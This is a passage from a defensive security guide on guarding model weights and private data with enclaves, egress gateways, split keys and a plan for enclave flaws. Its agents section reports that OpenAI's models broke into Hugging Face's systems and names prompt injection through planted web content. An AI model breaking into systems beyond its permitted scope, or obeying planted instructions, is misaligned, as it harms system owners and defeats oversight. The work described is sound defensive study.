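The calculation also assumes that an attacker has to defeat both controls, which is not always true. A user who exploits a bug in the serving software is already inside the enclave, so only isolation can keep that user from taking the weights. A patient note is small enough to get past any egress limit, so the enclave provides nearly all the protection. Two failures in the same year may also happen months apart. That helps if the developer repairs the first one quickly, but an attacker could keep a foothold and wait for the second.

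### Separate people, keys and suppliers

The developer can reduce common causes by looking for anyone or anything that could defeat both controls.

| Shared element | How it could defeat both controls | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator account | It can change both the key policy and the firewall rules | Give the jobs to different people with separate logins |
| The data-centre company | It can tap the memory and reroute the traffic | Put the gateway and key service elsewhere |
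| One hardware supplier | A flaw or stolen signing key could affect both the GPUs and the network equipment | Buy the gateway from another manufacturer |
| One management network | An intruder could reach both the servers and the firewall | Manage the firewall over a network of its own |

NVIDIA sells both GPUs with confidential computing and network isolation hardware, so a buyer can end up relying on one supplier for both controls. NVIDIA's *What Infrastructure Belongs in a Zero-Trust Multitenant AI Network?* recommends the company's own network switches and BlueField processors for separating customers on shared GPUs. Using one supplier for both makes support easier, but it makes both controls depend on that company's firmware and keys. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have limited bargaining power because so few companies make key AI hardware.

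Thiergart and colleagues follow a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency, but they require two suppliers only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. They require two people to approve operations on the weights or their keys, and suggest splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. The NIST text they build on warns that more varied equipment is also harder to manage, which can cause mistakes.

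Using different suppliers helps only if an attacker has to defeat both products. An Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU in the same enclave do not provide two layers of protection, because breaking the processor's protections is enough to reach the weights.

### Where an enclave can stand in for isolation

An enclave can replace some of the separation between customers in a shared data centre. ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines adequate against other customers and recommends confidential mode as an extra layer. A developer mainly worried about other customers can therefore share a server or network instead of paying for a private one, as long as it encrypts all traffic that leaves the enclave.

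An enclave can also replace much of the vetting, access limits and monitoring that a developer would otherwise need to keep host administrators away from the data. The developer can then accept administrators it has not vetted, provided that they have no physical access to the hardware and no unpublished flaw to exploit.

The enclave protects whatever its approved software does, so outgoing data and hostile code need separate controls. The site also remains responsible for physical custody of the GPU, because the weights are unencrypted there. *CloakLM* (2026), a research paper on protecting models while they run, says this is true of both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

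### Six deployments

The right order depends on who the main attacker is. A "gateway" here is a machine that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that the workload cannot reconfigure.

| Deployment | Main attackers | Adopt first | Add next | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own disconnected site | Insiders; malware on removable media | Isolation and guards | Enclaves for the most valuable models | Colluding staff |
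| The rented server | Intruders on the host; curious administrators | Enclave | Gateway with an egress limit | A provider that taps the memory |
| A partner's site abroad | Local staff and government | Physical custody | Enclave, then a gateway | Seizure of running servers |
| Private data sent to a provider | The provider's staff; intruders | Enclave with secure attestation | Limits on logging | The provider's own software updates |
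| A large training cluster | Intruders who spread between machines; insiders | Isolation | Enclaves for smaller jobs | An intruder already inside |
| Agents with internet access | The agent, or someone manipulating it | Sandbox and gateway | Enclave if the data are private or the host is rented | Misuse of permitted sites |

### The developer's own disconnected site

Disconnecting the site removes almost every remote attacker and is practical if few outsiders need the model. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI keeps proprietary technology on isolated, offline computers and controls office access with fingerprint scanners. Thiergart and colleagues would go further by keeping at least two authorised people in secure areas at all times and adding shielding to block the radio signals that computers emit.

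Once a network is disconnected, most of the remaining attackers are insiders. An enclave helps stop an administrator from copying the weights from memory to a portable drive. Using an enclave on a disconnected network takes extra work, because the verifier normally gets revocation data and reference values online, and staff have to carry in up-to-date copies instead.

The developer can reasonably skip enclaves for ordinary research models. If a state might want a model, the developer should use enclaves and require two people to approve each key release.

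### The rented server

The enclave comes first here because a firewall would not keep out the data-centre company's administrators. The developer can then add a gateway in a building the company does not control. The server may communicate only with this gateway, which forwards answers to the hospital and caps their total volume.

This arrangement limits what a software bug or poisoned library can send out, so the enclave and network isolation back each other up against outsiders. It protects much less against the data-centre company itself. A dishonest administrator who breaks the enclave can take the weights from the host and send them out over the company's own network, bypassing the gateway.

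If the developer considers that company hostile, it should not put the weights there. If it trusts the company but worries about individual employees or intruders, the combination is reasonable.

### A partner's site abroad

The US government has promoted exporting complete AI systems to allied countries since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. elsiejang1 warns that these deployments could expose weights to local employees, data-centre operators and governments.

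The developer first has to decide whether to deploy the model abroad. In a statement on its programme for partner countries, OpenAI says that some advanced models may pose risks incompatible with certain locations, and that it will assess the risk before each new deployment. It also promises hardware-backed security and says nobody will access its models without its direct approval.

Physical custody comes next, meaning the developer's own staff control who opens the servers. The enclave then protects the weights from people who manage the host remotely. Without physical custody, the enclave does little to protect them from a government that controls the building.

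OpenAI's 2024 statement suggests researching remote "kill switches" that would isolate a site or wipe its data. A key service can do part of this by refusing to release the key again, but a running server already has the weights in memory. The server's software could erase them if the key service doesn't renew its permission every hour. But the host could pause the virtual machine before the hour is up and keep the weights in memory for a physical attack. The developer should therefore send only models whose theft it could tolerate, unless it trusts the host government.

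### Private data sent to a provider

The hospital's main concern is the patient notes, so it needs an enclave, an attestation method that resists relay attacks, and software that it or an auditor has examined. The provider should enforce its logging limits in that software, as Apple and Meta do.

ANSSI is sceptical of ready-made "confidential services" because the provider controls them and, in its view, users can never meaningfully attest them. This is a fair warning about services that only promise to use enclaves internally, but it is too sweeping for services such as Apple's and Meta's, which publish their software images for outsiders to examine.

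The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Abuse monitoring is a particular difficulty because some program has to read requests to catch the dangerous ones. The provider can run that program inside the enclave and let out only a narrow alert, but the hospital should ask exactly what the alert contains.

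Such a service can also protect the provider's weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' queries. The provider therefore has a commercial reason to maintain those protections, but one flaw can expose both the weights and the queries. If the hospital cannot accept that risk, it can run a publicly available model on its own computers.

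### A large training cluster

Isolation comes first in training because enclaves still work poorly between servers, and the largest training runs need many servers. The developer should separate the cluster from its offices and the internet, give the management controllers their own network, and encrypt checkpoints with keys that no single employee can use. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes similar measures at OpenAI, with role-based access, separate network areas and a key service for secrets.

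Enclaves suit smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning a finished model on one server. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that fine-tuning and other post-training work need protection equivalent to that for inference. Developers can start with these smaller jobs and extend enclaves to larger ones as the hardware improves.

An intruder inside the cluster remains the main danger, because theft is hard to spot in such heavy internal traffic. The developer should therefore focus its monitoring on the few places where data can leave and on the storage that holds the checkpoints.

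### Agents that need internet access

An agent with internet access can cause harm on its own or by following instructions that someone planted on a website it reads. The first step is to separate the agent's tools from the model. The weights stay on a server with no internet connection, and the agent's commands run in a sandbox, a confined environment that holds no weights and few secrets. Only the sandbox can contact outside sites, and only through a gateway.

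After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company began requiring stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written or untrusted code, according to SecurityWeek. It also paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2024 that offline operation does not suit internet-facing tools, so for those tools the gateway has to provide most of the protection.

The gateway should allow only the sites a task needs. It should also hold the passwords for those sites and add them to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees them. An enclave is worth adding if the agent handles patient notes or runs on a rented server. Neither control stops an agent from misusing a permitted site, so the developer should require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo.

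### Joining the two controls

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design releases the key to the weights after attestation but does not check which network the server is on. The developer can add that check:

1. The enclave starts and opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, the only address that the network lets it contact.
2. The gateway forwards the request to the key service, which accepts requests from no other source.
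3. The key service checks the processor's and GPU's reports, their firmware versions and their identifiers against a list of approved machines.
4. If everything matches, the key service releases the key for that session and records the release.
5. The enclave loads the weights. All later traffic also passes through the gateway, which enforces a list of destinations and a limit on volume.

The network check makes a stolen key or forged report harder to use, because the attacker must also reach the gateway. But it does not prove where the server is, because a host on the approved network could relay messages from a machine elsewhere.

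The gateway's rules must not depend on software in the enclave. If that software alone decides where traffic goes, an intruder who takes it over can send data anywhere, so the network equipment should drop every packet not going to the gateway. The gateway cannot read the encrypted traffic between the hospital and the enclave, but it can count its bytes and check its destination.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider putting the key service inside the enclave, which would avoid a connection over an outside network. But such a service is hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage. For the rented server, a key service on the developer's own machines fits best, because it keeps the keys from the data-centre company.

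ANSSI points out that, with this separation, the service stops if the data centre, the key service or the connection between them fails. The developer can reduce this risk by running a second key service at another site, with the same approval rules.

The developer should also test the arrangement from inside. The NIST control behind Thiergart and colleagues' egress rule calls for regular exfiltration tests. For example, staff could try to send a large file of random numbers from the enclave to an outside address and check that the gateway blocks the transfer and raises an alarm.

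### The day someone publishes an enclave flaw

Someone will almost certainly find another flaw, and ANSSI advises users to include this in their threat model. The developer should decide in advance who can take a model offline, so that nobody has to argue about lost revenue during an attack. A workable plan is:

1. **Find the affected machines.** Compare the advisory with a list of every server's processor, GPU and firmware version.
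2. **Stop releasing keys to them.** Running servers already have the weights, so shut down those with the most valuable models or move the work elsewhere.
3. **Tighten the egress limit** on servers that must stay online, and watch the gateway more closely.
4. **Install the fix and raise the minimum version** in the key service's policy. Restart the servers and attest them again.
5. **Remove old software images from the policy**, to prevent what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks.
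6. **Replace every secret the enclave held**, including its server certificates and passwords, and tell customers whose data it may have exposed.

The egress limit can buy time for the fourth step. Suppose a fix takes 30 days to reach the server and a thief can compress the terabyte of weights to 125 gigabytes. The limit that keeps the theft from finishing within those 30 days is:

*R = 8S / t = 8 × 125 × 10⁹ / (30 × 86,400) ≈ 390,000 bits per second*

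That would still serve about 139,000 people each receiving ten pages of text a day. It would not protect the patient notes or stop a data-centre company that controls its own network, so the developer should immediately stop sending private data to an affected server.

Replacing the key that encrypts a model's weights has limited value if an attacker already has the old key and a copy encrypted with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise against using the same key for too many copies of a model. If each site has its own key, a key leaked from one site cannot decrypt the copies at the others.

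If a flaw affects only AMD or only Intel processors, the developer can move the service to a second site that uses the other manufacturer's processors, but it must prepare the software image and attestation policy for that site beforehand. Some flaws, such as those behind TEE.fail, will last as long as the hardware does. For those, the developer must either move to a better-guarded site or permanently remove the model from the affected machines.
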